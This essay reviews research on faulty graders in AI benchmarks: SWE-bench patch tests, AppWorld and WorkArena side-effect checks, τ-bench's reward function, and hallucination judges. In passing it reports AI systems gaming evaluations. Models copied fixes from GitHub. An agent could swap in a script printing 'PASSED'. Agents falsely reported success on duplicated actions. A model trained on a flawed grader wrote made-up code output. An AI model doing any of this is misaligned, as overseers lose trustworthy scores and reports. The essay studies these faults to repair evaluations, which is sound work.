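An auditor who reads only failures can't find a false acceptance. In the example of the thousand sorting functions, the auditor would find that 43% of the failures were correct, but would see none of the 240 wrong functions that passed.

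OpenAI's choice of 138 tasks for review also left out those whose tests accept almost any patch, because it excluded tasks that o3 solved in every run. Correcting the false rejections found in such an audit can only raise scores, since it turns fails into passes.

Aggarwal and Hu explain that one wrong patch that passes is enough to show that a test is too weak. A failing patch doesn't by itself show that a test rejects correct code, because the patch may be wrong.

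### Wrong patches among the passes

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds tests to find incorrect patches that SWE-bench had accepted. The tool uses a language model to write extra tests for a task, then runs them on the reference solution and on every agent's patch that had passed. If the results differ, two of the researchers examine the patch and the tests by hand.

In SWE-bench Verified, 26 tasks had tests that were too weak. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for these tasks, and 92 of the patches (15.7%) were wrong. One task, from the plotting library seaborn, requires a curve-fitting function that can handle missing data. The original test covers only missing data in both $x$ and $y$. A patch by an IBM agent removed missing values from $x$ and $y$ separately and raised an error if their lengths then differed. The patch passed the original test but failed a new one in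 which only $x$ had missing data.

Yu and colleagues also found faults in the program that reads test results from the log. Django's log sometimes splits one test over two lines, which made the program record a description such as "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. Correcting these faults exposed 79 patches that the grader had wrongly passed. Adding the new tests brought the total to 169 wrong patches, and 11 of the 45 agents on the leaderboard changed rank.

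UTBoost compares a passing patch with the reference solution, so it can't check tasks that no agent has passed. OpenAI's audit has the opposite limitation, since it covered only tasks that models often failed.

Running all of a project's existing tests would have caught some wrong patches. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's tests on the passing patches of three agents. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed.

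Wang and colleagues then had a language model write tests to distinguish each patch from the reference solution, and 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently. A patch can differ from the reference and still be correct, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. From all their results, they estimated that about 11% of passing patches were incorrect.

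One of the wrong patches was for a SymPy bug. When automatic simplification was turned off, SymPy rejected ordinary points with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted." The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever simplification was off. The error went away and the tests passed, but SymPy would then also accept points that did have imaginary coordinates.

### Stronger tests and their own false rejections

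Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) reported much larger numbers in *SWE-ABS*. They asked a language model for mutants of each reference solution (wrong patches that still passed the existing tests), and then for tests that would reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified, while UTBoost's tests rejected only 105. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

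New tests can also be too strict. The researchers inspected the tests for all 500 tasks and found that the tests for 53 tasks depended on details of the reference solution. They corrected these tests before calculating the figures above. Excluding the new tests for those 53 tasks would reduce the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or about 15%.

Some of the remaining rejections are debatable too. One Django task was to change how the program passes a database password to another program. The reference solution converts the password to text first, and 25 agents' patches did not. These patches worked for ordinary passwords but failed a new test that used a number as the password. According to the paper's summary, the issue for this task doesn't mention such passwords. Whether the 25 patches are wrong depends on how much a careful programmer should have anticipated.

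### How common are overly strict tests?

Aggarwal and Hu looked for overly strict tests in whole benchmarks, including tasks that agents usually solve. They gave two language models each task's description and tests and asked whether every correct fix by a competent developer would pass. They flagged a task only if both answers were no. On 206 held-out tasks, the method flagged 100 of the 112 known to have overly strict tests and 4 of the 94 known to be fine.

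It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23.4%) and 258 of the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro (35.3%). For SWE-bench Verified, the measured error rates allow a rough correction. If a fraction $p$ of tasks really have overly strict tests, then

$$0.234 = \frac{100}{112}\,p+\frac{4}{94}\,(1-p),$$

which gives $p\approx 22.5\%$. The correction is small, but it assumes that the models are as accurate on borderline tasks as on the clear cases used to measure them. The same correction isn't possible for SWE-Bench Pro, which has no set of tasks known to be fine.

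On average, the top 30 agents solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The same gap would appear if the models had just flagged hard tasks, so Aggarwal and Hu checked the flags by revising the tests. A language model loosened the requirements that seemed unfair. The revised tests still had to reject the unfixed code and accept both the reference solution and patches that had passed before. Aggarwal and Hu then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the fix itself, and 61% of them passed.

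Weakening a test will let some failed patches pass, whether or not the test was fair. As a control, the researchers had the model loosen tests for 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the loosened tests had wrongly accepted them.

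The difference between 61% and 29% is good evidence that many flagged tests rejected correct patches, but it doesn't show that every newly passing patch is correct. If all of them were correct, each of the top 30 agents would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points. The stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* lowered scores by an average of 14.6 points. The two studies may not have covered exactly the same agents, but their results suggest that sizeable errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out in the published scores.

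### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, discarded 89 and changed only the shared grading software for the rest, which left 642 tasks.

| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something unstated | 119 | 22 | Rejects correct patches |
| Description contradicts tests | 10 | 5 | Rejects correct patches |
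| Faulty grading setup | 228 | 19 | Rejects correct patches |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 | Accepts incomplete patches |
| Description gives away the solution | 18 | 4 | Makes the task too easy |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |

The 480 tasks repaired or discarded make up 66% of the benchmark. Many of the repairs were routine, such as running only the relevant tests instead of a project's whole test suite, so 66% is not the rate of wrong verdicts.

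The project used two audits that illustrate the selection effect. In the first, a language model compared each task's description with its tests and reference solution, without running anything, and a person reviewed the results. This audit flagged 161 tasks and could find both overly strict and weak tests. In the second, four combinations of model and agent software attempted every task, and a language model looked for reasonable patches that the tests had rejected. This audit flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first had missed. Some overly strict requirements became visible only when a capable agent wrote a reasonable solution that violated them. But the second audit examined only failed attempts, so it couldn't find weak tests.

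One task with weak tests involved a cache, which stores data for quick reuse. The tests checked only how the program handled errors, so a patch would pass even if its storage function did nothing and its retrieval function always reported that nothing was there.

When a test required something the task description didn't state, Dan and colleagues added the requirement to the description and left the test unchanged. If the test itself was wrong, they discarded the task. Leaving the tests unedited avoided the risk of making them too weak, which Aggarwal and Hu encountered. To check an edited description, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a fix from the new text. The researchers kept the edit only if that fix passed the hidden tests. The original SWE-bench lacked this kind of known-answer control, in which the fix is independent of the reference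 solution.

The researchers also closed off ways to pass without solving the task. One model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and only 237 of these still passed once the researchers blocked access. The original grader also ran in the environment the agent had just used, so an agent could replace the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED" and get full credit. The new version applies the patch to a clean copy of the project and runs the tests there.

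The best system solved 99.4% of the repaired tasks, and at least one system solved each of them. Dan and colleagues take this as independent confirmation that every task is solvable. The result is good evidence that the tests no longer reject everything an agent might reasonably write, but it can't show that the passing patches are correct. The models may also have memorized the original fixes, which are older than the models.

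The count of 34 tasks with weak tests is probably too low. Before these repairs, Yu and colleagues also tried their adversarial tests on 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that at least one agent had solved, and agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 points. Trying to get a wrong patch past a test apparently reveals more weaknesses than reading the test does, although some of the new tests may have been too strict.

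### A replacement benchmark

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its coding index because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories. According to The Decoder, it switched to DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve.

Two later audits seem to disagree about DeepSWE. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used a language model to score tests on qualities such as the strength of their assertions and whether they avoided details of one implementation, and people reviewed the results. 110 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks met this standard, compared with 461 of the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro. *TestJack* (2026) reports that 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks have underspecified descriptions.

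Both can be right, because a vague description causes false rejections only if the tests accept just one interpretation. *TestJack* examines two of the 29 tasks in detail. In both, every agent's attempt passed the official tests. For each task, the audit had generated a stricter test that the reference solution passed and every attempt failed. But the task description allowed both behaviours, so these failures didn't reveal faults in the agents' work, and adding the stricter tests to DeepSWE would have made its grading worse.

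## Agent benchmarks that misread the final database

SWE-bench grades the code an agent writes. Other benchmarks ask an agent to do a task in simulated apps or business software, such as changing a flight or requesting a payment. The agent's actions leave records in a database, and the grader checks those records to determine whether the agent succeeded.

A correct run has to meet two conditions, which Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, names with terms from program specification. The postcondition is that the requested change happened. The frame condition is that nothing else changed. Let $\Delta$ be the collection of record changes an agent made and $R$ the collection it was asked to make, ignoring details such as timestamps. Then

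$$\text{postcondition: } R\subseteq\Delta, \qquad \text{frame condition: } \Delta\subseteq R.$$

Both collections have to count repeats, because charging a customer twice is different from charging once. The gate that let an agent balance a ledger by deleting its transactions did not check the frame condition, which requires that everything the task doesn't call for changing stays the same.

### Editing a correct run

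Abrich tested the graders of two benchmarks, AppWorld and WorkArena. AppWorld agents operate simulated everyday apps through their programming interfaces. WorkArena agents use a browser to fill in forms and order items in ServiceNow, a business software platform. Both benchmarks come with reference solutions, so Abrich could apply mutation testing to an agent's actions instead of a program's code.

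Abrich starts with a reference solution that the grader accepts, edits one action, and runs the edited sequence from a fresh start. Abrich then reads the resulting records separately before running the benchmark's own grader. The separate reading is necessary because an edit may have no effect. For example, liking a song twice in AppWorld adds no second record.

In one AppWorld task, the agent must send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a work dinner. The reference solution sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last one, which created a fourth request and an extra notification. The edited run still passed all four of the task's tests.

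The duplicate passed because the grader matches requests to the expected shares using a lookup table with one entry per receiver. Suppose Ana owes \$20, Ben \$35 and Cleo \$25, and the agent asks Cleo for \$25 twice. The second request to Cleo goes into the same entry as the first, so the table ends up with the three expected entries. No other test counts the new requests. For the same reason, the sorting check in the first example had to count how often each value occurs.

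The tests for a music queue task have a similar gap. They compare the songs as sets, which ignore duplicates, so an agent can add the same song twice and pass.

Abrich repeated the last write in 48 AppWorld tasks, three variants of each of 16 templates. The grader passed 39 of the edited runs. To find out which repeats had an effect, Abrich used counters that record every row added, changed or removed in each table. In 33 of the 39 runs, the repeat added nothing to the counters. Abrich leaves these unconfirmed because the counters don't show whether the stored values were right. The other six are confirmed false acceptances, three each from the payment and song queue templates.

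Repeating the write increased the counters in 15 runs, of which the tests rejected nine and accepted six. That 6 out of 15 isn't an error rate for AppWorld, because Abrich chose the edits after reading the graders' source code. Variants of one template also almost always get the same verdict, so the six failures amount to two faulty templates.

Adding one assertion per template fixed the tests. The payment test now requires exactly one new request for each coworker who still owes money, and the song test requires the queue to grow by exactly the requested number of songs. The repaired tests rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs. AppWorld's guide for task authors recommends such counts.

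Abrich also ran the repaired tests on 13 saved agent runs that the original tests had passed, and all 13 passed again. In one of these runs, the agent had also started playing music without being asked. Counting the songs in the queue doesn't detect that, so the repaired tests still check only part of the frame condition.

### A warning that disappears with the page

WorkArena's form grader does try to check the frame condition. It compares the requested fields with the saved record and relies on a script in the web page to detect changes to the other fields. If one changes, the script sets a flag, and the grader gives a score of zero if it finds the flag. But the flag is stored in the page, so it is lost when submitting the form loads a new page.

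In each of 36 runs, Abrich filled in one extra field, submitted the form and confirmed that ServiceNow had saved the extra value. The runs covered 12 fields, three times each, on two of the four forms. When called once after submission, the grader passed all 36, along with a correct run paired with each. Another 48 planned pairs gave no result, either because the extra field was hidden or disabled or because WorkArena generated a new serial number that made the comparison invalid.

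The grader often runs more than once. *WorkArena* (2024) describes its validation functions as a source of real-time feedback, and the benchmark software calls the grader after each step. A step can contain several actions, so if an agent fills in a field and submits the form in one step, the grader runs only after the submission. Abrich also tested the same 12 fields with the grader called after every field entry.

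| Extra field | When the agent fills it | Runs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | First | 12 | Rejected before submission |
| Drop-down list | Last | 4 | Rejected before submission |
| Text, or a link to another record | Last | 8 | Passed |
| None (correct run) | | 12 | Passed |

The likely explanation is timing. A browser reports a change to a drop-down list as soon as the user picks an option, but a change to a text field only when the user leaves the field. If the text field comes last, the user leaves it by clicking "submit", and the flag disappears with the page moments after the script sets it. Abrich didn't trace this directly, and in two runs the flag survived submission for unknown reasons. A modified grader that kept the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

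### Omissions, wrong values and wrong tasks

Abrich also planted errors that break the postcondition. Some edited runs reported success without doing anything, some omitted the last write, and some changed a requested value.

| Planted error | Benchmark | Runs graded | Passed | Confirmed false acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong work | AppWorld | 168 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing or wrong work | WorkArena | 93 | 9 | 0 |
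| Unrequested change | AppWorld | 48 | 39 | 6 |
| Unrequested change | WorkArena | 36 | 36 | 36 |

The nine WorkArena passes in the second row were correct because the omitted field already defaulted to the requested value. The graders therefore rejected every harmful omission and wrong value that Abrich planted, and all the confirmed false acceptances were of edits that broke the frame condition. This contrast is partly due to how Abrich chose the edits, which was by reading the code for weaknesses.

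A grader might also accept any well-executed run without checking that it completes the assigned task. The wrong-task test checks for this by giving one task's grader a correct run of a different task. The most informative pairs are tasks that differ in a single detail, such as the amount or the recipient. The graders rejected the wrong run in all 118 of these pairs and in all 2,571 pairs of less similar tasks.

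In this test, a grader can reject for reasons unrelated to the difference between the two tasks. WorkArena's form grader checks for a marker that the browser stores on submission, so a grader run outside that browser session treats the form as unsubmitted even if the record exists. Abrich found that 57 of the WorkArena rejections depended on this kind of evidence, so they can't show that the grader distinguished the two tasks. A pass would also have needed further checking, because Abrich had no separate evidence that the original task was still undone.

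Abrich's own test program had a fault much like the one in SECTOR's holding-pattern test. An earlier version of the study reported nine more false acceptances, all on a form for registering hardware. The program that filled in the form shared a configuration object with the grader. When it generated a new serial number, it overwrote the number the grader expected, and the grader then compared the record with the program's own value. None of the automatic steps flagged this. Abrich found it later by reading the code and withdrew the nine results. (Abrich also runs a company that makes tools for checking whether automated actions had their intended effect, though the code and evidence are public.)

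### When the verdict is a training reward

Developers also use these graders to train agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, the grader's verdicts become numerical rewards, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, give a common formula for how strongly training favours attempt $i$:

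$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all attempts at that task.

Suppose a model attempts the payment task four times. One attempt is correct, one sends a duplicate request and two fail. AppWorld's original tests give rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, so $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.5. The correct attempt and the duplicate each get $A=+1$, and the failures get −1. With the count assertion, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the correct attempt gets about +1.73, and the duplicate and the failures each get about −0.58.

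Abrich names three published training methods that this affects, including *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) and *ProCredit* (2026). Each trains on 90 AppWorld tasks, the size of the released training set, which contains all three payment tasks. They calculate rewards differently, but only from test verdicts, so the duplicate gets the same reward as the correct run. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) has the same problem because it uses the same training set and rewards the fraction of checks passed.

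The practical effect depends on whether agents send duplicate requests. Of AppWorld's published runs from 2024, 249 created a payment request, and 29 of those made the same request call twice. At least six of the 29 left two identical requests in the database. All 29 failed, nine of them on a test that required exactly one new request. These runs were on other tasks, so they don't show how often agents would send duplicates on the faulty tasks.

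Duplicates also arise when an agent can't tell whether an action worked. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) simulated this situation in 25,930 runs. When a request had gone through but the confirmation was lost, leading models usually looked up the record and sent a duplicate in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still on its way, they found no record, tried again and created a duplicate in 56% of runs. Agents reported success in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate.

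Li's grader reads a log of every completed action instead of only the final records. If an agent charges a customer twice and then refunds one charge, the final balance may be right, but the grader still counts the duplicate charge. A frame condition on the final database can miss such harm.

Egashira and colleagues planted consistent errors in a grader for arithmetic problems to study their effect on training. When the grader rejected correct answers in one format, the model learned to avoid that format, and training only slowed down. Consistent false acceptances did more damage. When the grader accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving early. When it accepted any answer containing "python", the model learned to write code with made-up output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

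The AppWorld fault is also consistent but milder, because an agent still has to complete the task to earn the reward. Training would probably fail to correct a habit of sending duplicates rather than encourage agents to abandon the task. Abrich didn't train a model to test this.

### Comparing the whole database

A grader can compare the entire database with the expected result instead of using a separate assertion for each possible side effect. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for construction finance, saves the state before and after each run and compares the difference with lists of expected and forbidden changes. This covers the frame condition more broadly, but its designers have to allow for values that can legitimately vary and tasks with several acceptable outcomes.

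At the other extreme, MedAgentBench, a benchmark built on simulated medical records, grades changes without reading the records. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports that the agent receives an "executed successfully" message after each write, although nothing has been stored, and that the grader then uses this message as evidence. The benchmark's designers documented that writes are not carried out, but the agent doesn't see that documentation. Because no record changes, the score measures whether the agent sent the right request.

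τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, compares whole databases. An agent talks to a customer played by a language model and uses tools to change orders or reservations. To pass, it must leave the same database that the reference solution would produce, and its replies must contain certain required pieces of text. A duplicate order would make the databases differ. However, this works only if the grader reads the database that the agent left.

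### A grader that overwrites the evidence

Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, traced how τ-bench's reward function works. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the database the agent left. It then resets that database, carries out the reference solution in it and computes a second hash. The agent passes the database part if the hashes match, but the function never restores the database the agent left.

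Write $D_a$ for the agent's database, $D_r$ for the reference result and $h$ for the hash. The first time the function runs, it tests whether

$$h(D_a)=h(D_r).$$

This is the right comparison, and τ-bench's own runner uses only this first result, so the fault doesn't affect its scores. But the function leaves $D_r$ in place. If another program calls it again, it tests whether

$$h(D_r)=h(D_r),$$

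which is always true.

Chen's own evaluation software made that second call. It scored each conversation after the session had ended, when τ-bench had already run its reward function. In a minimal example, an agent that said goodbye without changing anything passed the database part of a task that required changes.

Others had already reported that the reward function leaves the reference data behind. Chen measured how this affected the scores of 4,320 saved conversations, covering four agents and 30 retail tasks. Under the faulty scoring, 4,194 passed the database part. The 126 that failed were presumably among the 137 conversations that reached the step limit, because those skip the faulty step.

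Chen repeated each agent's recorded tool calls on a clean copy of the database rather than rerunning the conversations, since the models might behave differently the second time. Chen then compared the resulting database with the reference. Only 2,883 conversations passed the database check. Overall success, which also requires the right text, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The correction turned 1,244 passes into failures and no failures into passes.

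Two checks support the replay's accuracy. All 33,402 tool responses matched the originals exactly, and the 137 conversations that the fault couldn't affect kept their original verdicts. The matching responses make a large replay error unlikely, though they don't prove that every hidden part of the database matched.

| Agent | Faulty score | Corrected score | Faulty rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
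| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 4 | 4 |

The ranking changed because the faulty scores mostly did not depend on the final database. Nearly every agent passed the database check, so the differences in score came largely from whether the replies contained the required text. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did very well on the text check but left the database in the wrong state more often than the two agents that overtook it.

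The original lead of 0.28 percentage points was too small to establish a winner. After the correction, Qwen3.7-Plus is 8.8 points ahead of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 15.6. Its lead of 1.2 points over Qwen3.8-Max could easily be chance. The size of the correction varied greatly by task, and scores fell by more than 40 points on nine of the 30 tasks.

### The grader's actions in the agent's record

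When τ-bench's reward function replays the grader's reference actions, the environment also records them in the same list as the agent's actions. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) saved this list as the actions the agent took. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examined 2,334 airline conversations published by HAL and found the grader's actions in 68% of the records. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, but the list contained the complete reference solution.

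Replaying those lists to check the scores would mean replaying part of the answer key, so Chen took the tool calls from the agent's message log instead.

Liu also found a fault in the opposite direction, which made an agent's score too low. τ-bench computes a reward only when a conversation formally ends, and HAL's general-purpose agent often stopped without triggering that ending. The grader ran on only 51% of its conversations, and HAL stored the rest as failures. When Liu graded them under the benchmark's own rule, the agent's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, closing its gap with an agent designed for the benchmark.

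Much of that gain came from tasks in which the right outcome was an unchanged database, which an agent can achieve by doing nothing. On tasks that required a change, the success rate rose less, from 28% to 33%. All 23 newly passing conversations on those tasks contained the required change, so their original failing grades were wrong. HAL's maintainers confirmed the problems and added notices to the leaderboard but did not change the published scores.

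Liu recommends preventing the contamination by running the reference solution in a separate environment and labelling each recorded action with who took it. Leaderboards could also report the fraction of runs that the grader scored, which would have revealed the missing verdicts.

### Planting faults in a grader

Chen also designed eight tests for graders. Five check how the grader treats the data:

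- Scoring a run leaves the database unchanged.
- Scoring it twice gives the same verdict and leaves the same state.
- The order in which the grader scores runs doesn't affect the verdicts.
- If the grader crashes, it restores the database and reports the error.
- When a session ends, the database and list of actions are as the agent left them.

The other three are known-answer controls. The grader must reject an agent that does nothing or only says the right words, accept the reference solution, and accept a required answer written in another permitted form.

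To measure how well these tests work, Chen made 21 faulty versions of the grader, including one that never restored the database and one that passed everything. Chen tried each version in τ-bench's retail and airline domains and in a small artificial one, for 63 combinations. In 57 of these, separate probes confirmed that the faulty grader behaved differently from the original. The eight tests detected 54 of the 57 and raised no alarm on the repaired grader. The probes found no difference in behaviour in the other six combinations, which may be equivalent mutants.

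All three misses came from the same planted fault, a grader that hides its own errors. The test for crashes causes a failure inside the grader and checks for an error. This grader never reports one, so the test lacked the condition it needed to run and recorded "not applicable".

Scoring each run twice and comparing only the verdicts detected none of the 57. If an agent has solved its task, a grader that replaces the database with the reference result will pass the run both times. Scoring twice would expose the τ-bench fault on a run where only the database was wrong, because the verdict would change from fail to pass. The test depends much less on which run it uses if it also compares the database and the list of actions.

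The detection rate applies only to faults Chen thought of and built, and two of the three domains share grading code. Chen also tried a real fault the tests hadn't been designed for. τ-bench looks for required numbers anywhere in the agent's reply, so a reply containing "540" satisfies a requirement for "54". None of the eight tests detected this fault, because the controls included no answer that was nearly right. The corrected success rate of 65.5% still uses this lenient matching, so it may be too high.

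The method also needs a known correct final database, which some benchmarks make hard to obtain. Chen tried to apply the tests to AppWorld but couldn't reconstruct the reference result from the benchmark's recorded calls, and so reports no detection rate for it. Abrich replayed AppWorld's reference solutions on other tasks, so a different test program might be able to recover the reference result.

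## A hallucination judge that counted reported errors

The graders for τ-bench and AppWorld read database records, but much of what AI systems produce is text. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. To measure how often a system hallucinates, developers often give a language-model judge a list of true facts and ask it to flag anything that contradicts them. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) withdraws the main result of an earlier version of the study because that result depended on a judge of this kind.

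### The withdrawn result

In Rodrigues's main experiment, three AI agents planned a trip. A planner wrote the itinerary, a booking agent handled flights and hotels, and an advisor covered weather and restaurants. One agent started with a wrong destination. In some runs the agents didn't synchronize what they knew, and in others they broadcast everything to the whole team. The judge compared each agent's output with six facts, such as the destination, the airport and the dates. The hallucination rate was the share of facts it flagged.

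In the first version, from June 2026, broadcasting raised the rate from 0.492 to 0.658. Rodrigues called this contamination and warned that it could lead agents to book non-refundable flights to the wrong city. In an unpublished revision of the experiment, broadcasting had a larger effect, raising the rate from 0.289 to 0.554, an increase of 0.265 (95% confidence interval 0.225 to 0.305).

Rodrigues then read 50 of the revision's outputs. The agents often reported that a teammate had a different destination while keeping the right one in their own plans. The judge had flagged these reports because they contained a value that contradicted the facts.

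### Asserting a claim and mentioning it

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", and "Dan said 'bananas'" mentions it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) showed that automatic moderation often misses this difference. People who rebut a false claim about vaccines usually have to repeat it. GPT-4 classified about 10% of such rebuttals as misinformation, and an older classifier trained to detect fake news misclassified 98% of them.

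Whether a claim counts as a hallucination depends on whether the writer is committed to it. *Zero-Shot Belief* (Murzaku and Rambow, 2025) uses a labelling scheme that records commitment separately for each source in a text. In "the booking agent says the trip is to Porto", the booking agent is committed to the claim about the destination, but the writer isn't committed either way.

A definition suited to teams of agents existed before Rodrigues's first version. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts an error as having spread to an agent only if the agent's output implies or relies on it. Its controlled experiments exclude mentions that the agent rejects. Reliance matters because an agent can recommend restaurants in the wrong city without stating that the trip goes there.

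### How reported errors bias a comparison

Suppose each fact in each output gets exactly one label. It is *asserted* if the output gives or relies on a wrong value as its own, and *attributed* if the wrong value appears only as what some other source says. Other facts are either correct or absent. Let $a$ be the share of facts that are asserted wrong and $t$ the share that are attributed. A judge that flags every contradiction measures the mention-sensitive rate,

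$$m=a+t.$$

Writing $\Delta$ for the rate with broadcasting minus the rate without it,

$$\Delta m=\Delta a+\Delta t.$$

Whether broadcasting makes agents hallucinate more depends on $\Delta a$, but the judge's answer is off by $\Delta t$, the change in the attributed rate. If agents reported each other's errors equally often with and without broadcasting, $\Delta t$ would be zero, and the comparison would be right even though the judge overstated both rates. Broadcasting makes equal reporting unlikely, because agents can report a teammate's error only if they have seen it.

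Suppose the trip is to Lisbon, but the booking agent's notes list Porto and its airport. Each agent writes one output, which gives 18 facts to label. Without communication, the booking agent uses both wrong values in its plan, and the other agents don't mention them. With broadcasting, the planner and the advisor keep Lisbon but each report both discrepancies, which adds four attributed facts. The booking agent describes the destination as disputed, which is a fifth attributed fact, but still lists a flight to Porto's airport.

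| | No communication | Broadcasting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserted | 2/18 = 0.111 | 1/18 = 0.056 | −0.056 |
| Attributed | 0 | 5/18 = 0.278 | +0.278 |
| Mention-sensitive | 2/18 = 0.111 | 6/18 = 0.333 | +0.222 |

The team asserts half as many errors as before, but its hallucination rate, as scored by the judge, triples. A developer who used this score to choose a protocol would favour one in which agents ignore each other or keep quiet about disagreements.

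### Re-scoring the outputs with four labels

Rodrigues re-scored 1,832 saved outputs from the revision, since the runs behind the first version can't be re-scored. Before making any judge calls, Rodrigues fixed the analysis plan, including the decision rules. Three judges, from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, labelled each of the six facts as asserted wrong, attributed, asserted correct or absent, and the majority label counted. If an output both reported a wrong value and planned on it, the judges had to label the fact asserted wrong, so an agent couldn't avoid that label by mentioning a conflict and then booking the wrong flight.

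The next table shows how each rate changed. Most agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and some on Meta's Llama 3.3. In the software task, a project manager, a developer and a tester plan a period of work. The last row compares teams that had planted errors to teams that had none, with no broadcasting in either group.

| Comparison | Original judge | Mention-sensitive | Attributed | Asserted | 95% interval for asserted |
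|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting, Haiku, travel | +0.2650 | +0.1996 | +0.2204 | −0.0208 | −0.0458 to +0.0041 |
| Broadcasting, Llama, travel | +0.2266 | +0.1922 | +0.1901 | +0.0021 | −0.0446 to +0.0488 |
| Broadcasting, Haiku, software | +0.0510 | −0.0016 | +0.0484 | −0.0500 | −0.1033 to +0.0033 |
| Planted errors, Haiku, travel | +0.1625 | +0.1442 | +0.0242 | +0.1200 | +0.1115 to +0.1285 |

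In the main comparison, the new judges reproduced about three quarters of the original effect when Rodrigues counted mentions. The other quarter came from facts on which the new and original judges disagreed. When Rodrigues counted only assertions, the effect disappeared. Both counts used the same labels, so a change of judge or outputs can't explain the difference. Splitting one label into several is useful because adding two of the new labels approximates the old score, and counting them separately shows what made up that score.

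The individual outputs fit this explanation. In 50 outputs, an agent had seen a teammate's wrong destination. The judges labelled 49 of these outputs as attributing the destination to another source and none as asserting it.

A score near zero could also mean that the new judges rarely label anything as asserted. The planted errors serve as a control for that. Planting them raised the asserted rate from 0.005 to 0.125, so the judges do label some wrong values as asserted. But the agents' instructions required them to state these values. Rodrigues acknowledges that the control doesn't show whether the judges would notice an agent adopting a teammate's error, which is what the withdrawn claim was about. Running the judges on handmade outputs in which an agent does this would test it directly.

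### Why a more capable judge would not have helped

The original judge followed its instructions. The reports did contain values that contradicted the facts, and a more capable judge would have found them too. If a judge flags every wrong assertion and a fraction $q$ of the attributed errors, the change it measures is

$$\Delta a+q\,\Delta t.$$

As the judge gets better at finding contradictions, $q$ approaches 1 and the bias grows. A majority vote among several judges wouldn't remove the bias, since all of them would be answering the same question.

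*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) reports an experiment on a similar confusion. The judge compared answers with short reference texts and tended to treat any information missing from the reference as a hallucination, even if it was true. The researchers varied two parts of the prompt separately. Telling the judge to distinguish missing information from contradicted information brought its verdicts closer to human labels, but giving it a more detailed decision procedure made no detectable difference.

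A capable model can also confuse mention with use when the prompt asks it to tell them apart. Gligorić and colleagues asked models whether a text used or mentioned harmful language. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of replies to hate speech and 23% of replies to misinformation, compared with 7% and 8% for the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 still made fewer errors overall, because it missed far fewer real uses. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the errors, and newer models may do better.

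### Reading the outputs behind a score

By reading outputs, Rodrigues discovered that many of the flagged statements were accurate reports, which the score of 0.554 did not show. Reading outputs has also exposed faults in other evaluations. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined records of 13 agents on the airline tasks of τ-bench. They looked first at tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which better agents did worse. They then had language models assess whether the failures were fair, and checked each question by hand.

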